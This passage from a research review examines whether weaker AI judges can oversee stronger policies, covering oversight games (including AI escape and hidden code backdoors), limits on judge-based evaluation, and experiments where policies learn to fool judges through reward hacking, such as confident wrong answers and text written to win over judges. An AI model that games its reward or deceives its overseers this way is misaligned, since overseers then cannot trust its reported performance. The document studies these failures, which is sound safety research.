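Smaller steps make each game easier for the overseer but add chances to fail. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best when the overseer has no head start. When the game strongly favours the overseer, the best number of steps approaches D × ln(10)/400, where D is the overseer's deficit in points. This is about 2.3 steps for a deficit of 400 points. Even then, the chain helps only modestly in the table. Most of the success comes from the head start, which plays a similar role to the generation–verification gap in that checking has to be easier than getting past the check.

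The four games in the paper differ in their head starts and slopes. Using the fitted ratings and the best number of steps for each game, Engels and colleagues estimate these success rates at a deficit of 400 points:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue for opposite answers | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As a group of five villagers, find the player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
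| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden fault that another model added to a Python program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping its developer in a simulated story | 9.4% |

A judge that flips a coin wins half of its debates, while a random player almost never wins the other games, so debate's much higher success rate partly reflects its higher baseline. The meaning of 51.7% also depends on the number of steps. Suppose an old model judges a debate between two copies of a model 200 points stronger, and that stronger model then judges a debate between two copies of a third model, another 200 points stronger. If each judge picks the right answer 72% of the time, both are right 0.72 × 0.72, or about 52%, of the time, even though each is clearly better than chance. If the same 52% came from a single debate across the full 400 points, the judge would be almost guessing. A policy rewarded by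 that judge would win 52% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 48% of the time when it argued for the wrong one, so the reward would barely favor right answers.

A deficit of 400 points is also far larger than the one a developer would face between generations. The models in the games had general ratings from 1103 to 1377, a range of only 274 points, so these success rates extrapolate beyond any pairing that Engels and colleagues tested. Ten of the models clearly match an entry on Epoch's index, and a straight-line fit gives about nine Elo points per index point. On that conversion, 400 Elo points are about three years of progress at the frontier, while a six-month-old judge is about 65 points behind. In a game that favours neither side, that judge would win 41% of the time, compared with 9% at 400 points. The conversion is rough, since all ten models came out by early 2025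 and the chatbot ratings partly reflect style, but it suggests that the 400-point figures are more relevant to overseeing a model several generations ahead than to judging the next one.

### What the games leave out of reinforcement learning

Engels and colleagues prompted the opponents in these games to deceive but didn't train them, so an opponent that won didn't become more likely to repeat what had worked. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to do so, which makes the judge's average win rate before training a poor guide to how well it will perform during training.

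In Backdoor Code, more capable models won more often as attackers, but only because more of their backdoors worked. Working backdoors from more capable models were no more likely to escape detection than those from less capable models. Rewarding models for escaping detection could plausibly teach them to hide backdoors better, and then the measured ratings would no longer apply.

In other respects the games are stricter than training. A single win for the opponent counts as a complete failure of oversight, whereas a training run uses many thousands of verdicts and can still succeed if some are wrong, as long as the errors don't favour a particular kind of bad answer.

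The chain also treats its steps as independent by multiplying their probabilities. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on each other, which could compound or reduce errors. For example, a model trained by a judge that rewards confident mistakes may reward the same mistakes when it judges its successor. The first judge's error could then persist through the whole chain, even if each judge is fairly close in ability to the model it trains. The paper leaves reinforcement learning from human feedback to future work.

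### Measuring a model that is better than its judge

A weaker judge also makes it harder to measure how good the new model is. Developers can correct for a judge's errors by collecting some ground truth, and *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) works out how much a judge can reduce the amount they need.

Suppose a developer wants to know a model's accuracy. The judge marks a very large number of answers, and experts mark a small random sample of n answers that the judge has marked too. The developer takes the judge's average on the large sample and adds the average difference between the experts' marks and the judge's on the small one:

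estimate = average judge score + average (true score − judge score)

This removes the judge's bias. A refined version gives the judge's scores less weight when they are unreliable, and on average it never does worse than using the expert labels alone. To reach a given precision, it needs at least 1 − ρ² times the usual number of expert labels, where ρ is the correlation between true scores and judge scores. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better in this setting, however many answers the judge scores.

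They then prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers. The judge can therefore save at most half of the expert labels.

An example shows where the half comes from. Suppose a model and its judge are each right 90% of the time, so over 100 answers each makes 10 mistakes. In the best case for measurement, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers and 10 right ones. A rejected answer then has a 50% chance of being wrong, and experts still have to find out how many of the rejected answers are. Here ρ² is 0.44, so a developer who would need 1,000 expert labels without the judge would still need about 560. If the judge instead accepted 5 of the wrong answers and rejected 5 right ones, it would be right just as often, but the developer would need about 800 labels.

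The theorem assumes that scores are either right or wrong, that the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, and that experts label a random sample, without the developer using any model of which questions are hard. Comparing the judge's error rate with the model's also makes sense only if judging is about as hard as the task. If checking is much easier, a judge can be weaker in general and still make far fewer mistakes than the model it evaluates, and the theorem doesn't cover such a judge. Dorner and colleagues give a more general bound that does. With the correction method above, a judge that makes ε times as many mistakes as the model can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of at most 2/ε. If the judge makes a fifth as many mistakes, the limit is a factor of ten instead of two.

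In practice the savings were smaller. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, they stayed below a factor of two even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama-3-70B. They exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. With Llama-3.1-405B as the judge, doing so raised the saving for Llama-3-70B slightly above two, but the saving for the stronger Claude 3.5 stayed below two.

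The theorem also applies to human graders. If non-expert workers grade a model's answers less accurately than the model answers the questions, their grades are worth little compared with expert labels.

### Does the limit apply to training?

The theorem is about how many expert labels are needed to measure accuracy, and a judge that does little to reduce that number can still be useful for training. The judge in the example that rejects 10 wrong answers and 10 right ones saves only 44% of the expert labels. But if the developer trains the policy on the answers it accepts, all 80 are right. For training, the judge has to prefer right answers to wrong ones, but its estimate of the policy's accuracy can be biased. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so a judge that marks every answer down by the same amount does no harm. A policy can therefore keep improving after it overtakes its judge,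 as Google DeepMind's policy did for part of its run in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues.

Another result in the paper is more worrying for training. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. One model gets the same 80 right plus another 5, and a better model gets those 80 right plus another 15. The first agrees with the judge on 95 questions and the second on only 85, so the judge ranks them in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal happens whenever such a judge ranks models that get everything it gets right, plus some further questions. They illustrate it on MMLU, with GPT-4 judging imaginary models made by correcting some of Claude Sonnet's mistakes. Labels from Llama-3-70B also changed the ranking of ten real models considerably, but didn't fully reverse it.

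If developers used the same kind of agreement as a reward, training would push the policy back towards the judge's mistakes. This is a risk when a judge solves the problem itself and then checks whether the results match. A judge that follows the policy's working can recognise a correct answer that it wouldn't have found, but it may also be persuaded by a wrong one.

The limit on labels matters most when developers check whether a run is going well, because they then need to measure the policy's accuracy against ground truth. For a policy that is right about 90% of the time, a standard error of one percentage point requires 900 labels. If the judge is no more accurate than the policy, its verdicts can reduce this to 450 at best. The judge's bias also depends on the model it evaluates, so a correction measured early in the run may not hold later. With new labels for each check, ten checks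 at this precision would need at least 4,500 labels.

Developers can save labels by using what they already know about the judge's errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the rates at which a judge accepts right and wrong answers in the estimate, and allows these rates to differ between kinds of answer. In the simplest case, if a judge accepts 90% of right answers, 20% of wrong ones and 76% of all answers, the policy must be right 80% of the time. But reward hacking changes these rates. If the policy learns tricks that raise the acceptance of wrong answers to 60% while its accuracy stays at 80%, the judge accepts 84% of all answers. A developer who still used the old rates would conclude that accuracy had risen to 91%.

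## Experiments that vary the strength of judge and policy

Researchers had often seen policies exploit their judges, but they had not measured the effect carefully because human labels are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a gold evaluator, a model of 6 billion parameters whose scores they treated as ground truth. They trained smaller reward models, which are judges that output only a score, to imitate the gold evaluator, and then trained policies on the smaller models' scores. The gold evaluator's rating of the policy, R, first rose and then fell, roughly along the curve R = d(α − β ln d), where d measures how far training has moved the policy from its starting point. This curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The constant α was about the same for every reward model from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, but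 β was smaller for the larger ones, so a policy trained against a larger reward model could move further before its quality declined, and it reached a higher peak. The policy's size made much less difference. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, and the reward model overrated them by almost the same amount. Gao and colleagues tested only these two policy sizes and considered their models too weak to manipulate a judge actively.

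This result is some evidence against the idea that the capability gap protects a judge from exploitation. If the gap matters, a more capable policy should exploit the same judge sooner, whereas the policy's capability should make no difference if only the judge's quality matters. Most experiments cannot distinguish these explanations, because replacing a judge with a better one also widens the gap.

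### Pairings in which the weaker judge has the larger gap

Wang designed the GSM8K runs to separate the two explanations. They combine two Qwen2.5 policies, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, with eight frozen judges in 12 pairings, with two to four runs each. Before running the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, Wang named two comparisons in which the weaker judge has the larger gap, because the policy it scores is much weaker too. Wang's gap is the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. With logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)), the first comparison gives:

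- 3-billion judge, 0.5-billion policy: logit(0.844) − logit(0.33) = 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40
- 7-billion judge, 1.5-billion policy: logit(0.873) − logit(0.61) = 1.93 − 0.45 = 1.48, or 1.49 with unrounded figures

To measure hacking, Wang sets a pass mark for each pairing so that the judge passes 80% of the policy's right answers before training. At this point the judge also passes a share FPR₀ of the wrong answers, and training raises this share to FPR. The fooled fraction h is the part of the possible increase that has happened:

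h = (FPR − FPR₀)/(1 − FPR₀)

The 3-billion-parameter judge, for example, passed 26.5% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at the start and about 86% of them between steps 101 and 150, so h rose to about 0.8. Wang records the step at which h reaches 0.5 and the average of h over steps 101 to 150. We can call this average the depth of the hacking.

The wider gap did not protect the judge. With a gap of 2.40, the policy reached h = 0.5 after 26 steps, compared with 90 steps at a gap of 1.49, and the hacking went twice as deep. Faster change per step does not fully explain this, because the small policy reached h = 0.3 after less than half as much change in its output probabilities. The second comparison points the same way, with 19 steps at a gap of 1.76 and 37 steps at a gap of 0.99.

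These are all 12 pairings, ordered by the judge's AUC before training:

| Judge | Policy's parameters | AUC | Gap | Steps until h = 0.5 | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5 billion | 0.885 | 2.75 | 192 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5 billion | 0.873 | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5 billion | 0.844 | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5 billion | 0.842 | 2.38 | 44 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5 billion | 0.829 | 2.29 | 25 | 0.85 |
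| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5 billion | 0.808 | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5 billion | 0.762 | 1.87 | 39 | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5 billion | 0.759 | 1.86 | 19 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5 billion | 0.740 | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5 billion | 0.702 | 0.41 | 30 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5 billion | 0.697 | 0.39 | 46 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 0.677 | 0.29 | 21 | 0.97 |

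The 192 steps in the first row are an estimate, since only one of the four runs got that far. Across the table, the rank correlation with depth is −0.69 for AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 for the gap, with an interval that includes zero. So the judge's skill predicts how deeply a policy will fool it, but the gap may not.

AUC still leaves much of the difference between judges unexplained. Against the same policy, the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended at depths of 0.37 (Qwen), 0.67 (Llama) and 0.85 (OLMo), although their AUCs all lie between 0.829 and 0.885. The 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge have practically the same AUC and the same gap, but the policy took 44 steps to half-fool the Llama judge and 26 to half-fool the Qwen judge. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge took far longer to fool than any other, with either policy.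 The first comparison may therefore show only that this judge is unusually robust.

### Why 12 pairings cannot settle the question

For a given policy, Wang's gap is the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus a constant, so it ranks each policy's judges (seven for the smaller policy, five for the larger) in the same order as AUC does. The two measures differ only in where they place one policy's pairings relative to the other's, because the gap adds about 1.2 to every pairing with the smaller policy. As evidence on the gap, the 12 pairings therefore amount to a single comparison between two policies. Wang estimates that the correlation with depth is 0.38 stronger for AUC than for the gap, but the interval runs from zero to 0.95 and is probably too narrow because the pairings share judges and policies.

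The problems are also harder for the smaller policy, which solves only a third of them. This may be why it fooled some judges sooner, since Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems. If so, a developer who widens the gap between judge and policy by training a weaker policy on the same problems could make hacking more likely.

When the reward was ground truth, only the 1.5-billion-parameter policy clearly improved. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy gained 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error. In seven of the 12 pairings, the policy may therefore have had little to learn from any judge, which would leave exploiting the judge's errors as the main way to earn more reward. A policy that can still improve at the task might start exploiting those errors later.

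Rising accuracy during training can overstate how much the policy has learned. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the accuracy of the larger policy's random samples rose by 23 points in 50 steps, while the accuracy of its most probable answers rose by only 3.5 points, which is within the margin of error. The policy had mostly become more consistent. Wang saw the same early rise with ground truth as the reward, so the rise is not evidence of reward hacking or of much learning.

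Training did more damage with some judges than with others. After 150 steps, the smaller policy still solved 33% of the held-out problems when trained against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, but only 9% with the 1.5-billion Qwen judge and 2% with the 1-billion OLMo judge. The gap in the OLMo pairing was 1.86, wider than in the pairing where the larger policy kept its full accuracy of 61%.

The policies got wrong answers accepted without unusual tricks. Wang and an AI agent read 220 accepted answers that the automatic check had marked as wrong. The first error was a wrong plan for solving the problem in 127 of them and an arithmetic slip in 54. The answers were fluent, confident and usually shorter than the wrong answers that the judges rejected. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a similar pattern on GSM8K, where the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy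 stayed at 20%. Using stronger judges did not fix this.

Only one of Wang's pairings has a judge smaller than its policy. Qwen3-0.6B resisted the 1.5-billion-parameter policy for 30 steps, compared with 21 for a judge of the policy's own size, so there is no sign that the smaller size hurt. But Qwen3-0.6B solves nearly as many problems as the policy, and the policy fooled both judges almost completely. The pairing therefore provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the policy at the task.

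### Better judges for the same policy

Experiments with larger models and tasks whose answers are harder to check confirm that a better judge helps. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy to answer open-ended questions in medicine and science. The judge decided which criteria in each question's rubric the answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI.

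The researchers used a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, to check the judge's work. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met by the policy and calculated the share of these judgments that all three models rejected. If this share rises, the policy is increasingly learning things that only its own judge rewards.

| Judge | Subject | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Rejected share of new credits during training |
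|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak judge gave two to four times as many false credits as the strong one. Over the training runs it gave about seven times as many. Error rates on ordinary answers understate the benefit of a better judge, because training moves the policy toward answers that a weak judge wrongly credits. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

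The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, such as giving an answer credit for a two-part criterion when it met only one part. The strong judge also could not make up for what the rubric left out. Judges who had the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers, but judges without it preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. An even stronger judge using the same rubric would probably produce the same result.

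Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested whether a judge larger than its policy still brings gains. The task was creative writing, which has no ground truth. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes, and used it as the gold evaluator. Smaller Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, learned to judge from pairs of stories that it had labelled. A policy with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters then wrote two stories per prompt, the judge picked the better one, and training made that story more likely relative to the other. Each policy's Elo rating came from the gold evaluator's comparisons of stories from different stages and runs.

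With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judges that answered without reasoning, the average rating over each run's five best checkpoints was 1467 for a 4-billion judge, 1513 for an 8-billion judge and 1630 for a 14-billion judge. The gap between the lowest and highest ratings means that the policy trained with the 14-billion judge would win about 72% of comparisons against the one trained with the 4-billion judge. Ratings thus kept rising as the judge grew well beyond the size of the policy. The trend was less regular among judges that reasoned before answering, where the 8-billion judge led to a slightly higher rating than the 14-billion one (1488 against 1437).

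However, a larger judge mostly delays reward hacking. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate the scores of gpt-oss-120b on general requests, then used these judges to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. Among judges that didn't reason, larger ones delayed the hacking and usually led to a higher peak score from gpt-oss-120b. But by the end, every policy trained with these judges was exploiting its judge severely, including the 4-billion-parameter policy with a judge 3.5 times its size. Most of the policies had the highest possible score from their own judge by then, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b had fallen.

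Both explanations predict these results, because each better judge also had a larger lead over its policy. Only experiments that vary the policy can distinguish between the two explanations.

### Stronger policies for the same judge

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. If hacking depended on the capability gap between judge and policy, these policies should have exploited the judge more than the 7-billion-parameter one did. But for all three sizes, the rejected share of new credits started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. This is the cleanest evidence that the judge's quality matters more than the gap, because the judge, rubrics and questions stayed the same while the policy grew more than fourfold. However, the judge was poor from the start, even for the smallest policy. The larger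 policies never trained against gpt-oss-120b, so the experiment doesn't show whether a good judge remains good when a much stronger policy trains against it.

In Wang's runs, four judges were each used to train both policies. With three of them, the larger policy took slightly longer to reach h = 0.5. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, it took 90 steps and the smaller policy took 192, but this gap depends on the threshold, because h levels off just below 0.5 in these runs. At a threshold of 0.3, the two policies took 45 and 49 steps. The larger policy never fooled a judge to a clearly greater extent than the smaller one did. Together with the two policy sizes tested by Gao and colleagues, this makes three experiments in which a stronger policy did not consistently exploit its judge more.

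Raychev and colleagues found an exception with a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before answering. Policies of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were still near their best when training ended at about step 460, but the 4-billion policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion policy around step 130. Between step 320 and the end, the judge's rating of the 4-billion policy rose by about 160 points while the gold evaluator's fell by about 300. The larger policies seem to have exploited the judge's weaknesses sooner, as the gap explanation predicts.

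The exception is limited, because the same gap in size had a very different effect with another judge. With a judge of the same size that didn't reason, the 8-billion-parameter policy kept improving until about step 450. Even under the reasoning judge, that policy had the highest peak. Each curve comes from a single run, and Raychev and colleagues don't claim to know why larger policies declined earlier.

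In a formula fitted to all 16 combinations of policy size, judge size and judge type, doubling the size of a judge without reasoning goes with a gain of 136 Elo points, and doubling the policy's size goes with a gain of 176. With reasoning judges, the gains are 116 and 119. The policy therefore ends up better when only its own size doubles, even though this halves the judge's relative size. An 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter judge reached an Elo rating of 1645, about the same as a 4-billion-parameter policy with a 14-billion-parameter judge. These ratings show that a developer who wants the best final model would not gain by shrinking the policy to preserve the gap. They are not evidence that larger policies exploit the judge any less, because larger policies already write better stories before this training.

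### Accuracy is a poor guide to which judge trains best

Developers usually measure a judge's quality by comparing its verdicts with trusted labels on a fixed test set. In experiments by Raychev and colleagues, judges that reasoned were more accurate on such a test than judges that answered directly, at every size. But when the judges were used for training, those that answered directly produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings, with an average lead of 126 Elo points at the peak. The two kinds of judge also learned in different ways, so reasoning may not explain the difference.

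Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several stages of its training and used each version to train a policy. The most accurate version, at 82.3%, produced a worse policy than an earlier version with 79.2% accuracy.

One likely reason is that people wrote the stories in the test set, while the judge has to score stories written by the policy. Also, when a judge picks the worse of two stories, the size and direction of the update depend on the stories, so two judges with the same error rate can push a policy in different directions. Raychev and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but did not measure it.

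Liu and colleagues found a similar mismatch between a judge's agreement score and the results of training with it. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, their 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8, and a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 85.9. Training with the 14-billion judge led to severe hacking, while gpt-oss-120b's ratings of policies trained with the 4-billion judge kept rising. Giving the 14-billion judge a rubric for each request raised its agreement to 89.7 but did not prevent the hacking.

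The mismatch is even larger for crude tricks. Lyu and colleagues tested how well measurements taken before training predicted which tricks policies would exploit. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the judge's overall accuracy scored 0.379, worse than guessing, while the rate at which it accepted each trick scored 0.937. A developer choosing a judge learns more from its worst errors on answers the policy can produce than from its average accuracy. Wang's AUC did better than accuracy did here, perhaps because it was measured on the policy's own answers and with judges that had no special training.

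### When the gold evaluator is wrong too

Outside arithmetic, these experiments use another model to measure success. The gold evaluator of Raychev and colleagues matches Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human stories, but nobody checked its verdicts on the policies' stories against human opinion. Two results give reason to doubt those verdicts. At its peak, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge without reasoning opened 94% of its stories with the same line. In a follow-up test, a different and larger Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories from policies trained by judges with and without reasoning. It rated the story from the policy trained without a reasoning judge higher in 42 pairs, which is no better than chance.

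Raychev and colleagues found that judges that reasoned usually trained worse policies, while Liu and colleagues found that they usually trained better ones. But the gold evaluator reasoned only in Liu's study. Liu and colleagues also found that reasoning judges did well only if they had learned from gpt-oss-120b's own written reasoning. In both studies, then, the judge that more closely resembled the gold evaluator did better. This may mean that it was a better judge, or just that it shared the evaluator's preferences and weaknesses. Raychev and colleagues mention the second possibility as an untested explanation of part of their result.

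For one policy in the second study, the high ratings were undeserved. gpt-oss-120b's ratings of an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then very quickly. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 of the policy's answers and found that it consistently wrote text designed to win over a judge instead of doing what the user had asked. They rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to warn against this behaviour, without success.

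The policy also fooled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in its training. On the creative-writing questions of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which put the policy ahead of several much stronger models. The policies built from the other two base models scored lower.

gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 are generally far more capable than an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The policy did not need access to either of them, because it trained against a small judge that had learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and may have picked up its weaknesses. A large capability gap therefore does not guarantee protection against a policy that has trained enough against a similar judge. The case also weakens the evidence from every experiment that relies on a gold evaluator, since anyone who looked only at the ratings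 would have counted this run as a success.

### A wide gap or a good judge

On balance, these studies support keeping a good judge more than they support keeping the judge more capable than the policy. The two recommendations conflict when the policy becomes stronger and the judge stays the same, and in most such comparisons the hacking did not get worse. Wang's small policy fooled far more capable judges, and Liu's fooled models it had never trained against. The main evidence against this conclusion is the early decline of the larger policies under Raychev's reasoning judge, but that result rests on single runs and a learned evaluator.

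This conclusion comes mostly from experiments whose judges were either at least as capable as their policies or so poor that even a weak policy could exploit them. Frontier developers need to know what happens when a judge that works well at first falls clearly behind its policy during training. The Gemini runs by Kenton and colleagues are closer to this case. Their frozen judge was weaker than its policy, and the policy ended up exploiting it. But in Liu's runs, policies also exploited judges larger than themselves, so hacking does not necessarily start because the policy has overtaken the judge.

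A judge's quality also depends on the policy. All four judges that Wang tested with both policies had a lower AUC on the stronger policy's answers. The drop ranged from 0.012 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge to 0.065 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama judge. The best judge's AUC fell the least, which suggests that a good judge can tolerate some improvement in the policy. But the drops also mean that the capability gap between judge and policy may matter indirectly, because a good judge may gradually stop being good as the policy improves.

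When a developer chooses a judge for a given policy, the two pieces of advice usually agree, because the better judge also has the larger lead. They differ when no stronger judge exists. Training a smaller policy would restore the gap, but these experiments don't suggest that it would make the judge safer. A judge with a negative gap may still be usable if it rarely accepts the current policy's wrong answers. To check this, the developer needs ground truth for a sample of those answers. The check has to be repeated during training, since Wang's policies half-fooled most of their judges within 50 steps.

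## Training runs in which a model rewards itself

In most of the experiments above, the judge and the policy were separate models, and the judge's weights did not change. In self-rewarding, one model is both judge and policy. The equations of Sun and colleagues imply that this model can keep improving only if its judging keeps up with its answering, but researchers have measured judging much less thoroughly than answering.

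### The procedure and its first results

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started from Llama 2, a base model with 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they had a model score answers that people had already ranked, and kept the verdicts that agreed with the human ranking. Each round of self-rewarding then has four steps:

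1. The model writes four answers to each new prompt.
2. The same model scores each answer from 0 to 5, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times, and the average counts.
3. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a preference pair. If the scores are equal, the researchers discard the pair.
4. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The resulting model writes and judges the answers in the next round.

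The training method in step 4 is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it minimises

−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability that the model gave it at the start of the round, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β controls how far the model moves. The scores themselves do not appear in the formula. They only decide which answer is y⁺ and which is y⁻, so a judge that gave every answer half a point more would produce the same training.

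Yuan and colleagues count the initial fine-tuning as the first of their three rounds, so the model rewarded itself in two of them:

| | Before self-rewarding | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average length of those answers, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
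| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |

AlpacaEval 2 is a set of 805 general requests on which GPT-4 picks the better of two answers. GPT-4's preference for long answers may explain part of the gain, since the model's answers more than doubled in length. Human raters also preferred the later models in a blind comparison on 50 prompts, but the raters were the researchers. The model did not improve at mathematics.

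The last row measures the model's judging against a standard from outside the training loop. The three-point rise is small compared with the earlier rise from 65.1% to 78.7% agreement, which came from training on human-labelled judging examples before self-rewarding began. The test covers only about 190 prompts, so three points is not much more than chance variation. It also uses answers written by people, but during training the judge scores the model's own answers. It could have become worse at judging those without affecting this figure.

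Yuan and colleagues also used an outside judge to decide when to stop each round of training. Every 200 steps, Anthropic's Claude 2 compared the model's new answers with those from the previous checkpoint.

### A decline in the third round

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, continued for three rounds of self-rewarding with two smaller models, Zephyr (7 billion parameters) and a version of Llama 3 (8 billion). Both had already gone through DPO on a public set of preference pairs. In one set of runs, the model wrote scores using the rubric from Yuan's experiment. In the other, the model wrote no verdicts, and the researchers used its implicit reward:

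r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The implicit reward is the quantity that DPO compares between two answers. It is high if the previous round of training made an answer more likely, so the model's own changes in probability serve as the judge. This reward strongly favoured length, and the preferred answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones until Chen and colleagues subtracted a penalty for length. They could also mix in pairs from the original preference data to keep the model from relying entirely on its own scores.

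The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, in percent, after a correction for length:

| Model and type of score | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, written | 12.7 | 15.4 | 14.1 | 14.0 |
| Zephyr, implicit | 12.7 | 19.0 | 20.7 | 14.0 |
| Llama 3, written | 18.2 | 20.3 | 21.8 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3, implicit | 18.2 | 25.1 | 27.6 | 20.6 |

The third round undid most of the progress in three of the four cases, and Llama 3 with written scores ended below its starting point. Zephyr with written scores had stopped improving after the first round.

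It is not clear that worse judging caused the decline. Chen and colleagues compared the implicit reward with the preferences of GPT-4o, an outside judge, and found 70% agreement on 500 pairs. But all the pairs came from the first round, so the figure doesn't show whether the implicit reward was still as good a judge in the third. The researchers instead suspect that using the same prompts in every round caused the decline.

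A comparison run in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) fits this suspicion. Llama-3-8B-Instruct rewarded itself with written scores for four rounds, each using 5,000 prompts drawn from a pool of 20,000. Its length-corrected win rate rose from 26.9% after the first round to 30.4%, 34.9% and 35.5% after the next three, which shows that a decline in the third round is not inevitable. Fresh prompts may not be the whole explanation, because the two experiments used different starting models and the comparison run also favoured shorter answers when scores were close.

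### Training the judge as well

The main experiment in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* tested a way to prevent this levelling-off. Yuan's procedure rewards only better answers, so any improvement in judging is a side effect. The new method gives the same model a third role, judging its own verdicts.

The model writes 11 verdicts on each answer. For each prompt, the method selects the answer whose scores vary most, since the judge is least certain about it. The model then compares that answer's verdicts two at a time, in both orders, and picks the one that applies the rubric more accurately. Elo ratings computed from these comparisons identify the best and worst verdicts, and DPO trains the model to prefer the best. The model was trained to answer in all four rounds but to judge only in the first two.

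The answers improved more than in the comparison run, reaching a win rate of 39.4% instead of 35.5%. The evidence for better judging is weaker. The researchers compared the model's judgments with those of GPT-4, which took no part in the training, on pairs of answers written by the starting model. On 170 pairs for which GPT-4 had a consistent preference, the two agreed 56.0% of the time at the start and 57.4% after four rounds, compared with 53.0% in the run without judge training. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error is about seven points either way.

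In another test, the model picked its highest- and lowest-scoring answers out of seven, and GPT-4 then compared the two. By the end of training, the model's agreement with GPT-4 had risen from 55.8% to 64.5% with judge training, but it had reached 64.4% without it. The run with judge training was almost seven points ahead after the second round, so it may have had better preference pairs at that stage.

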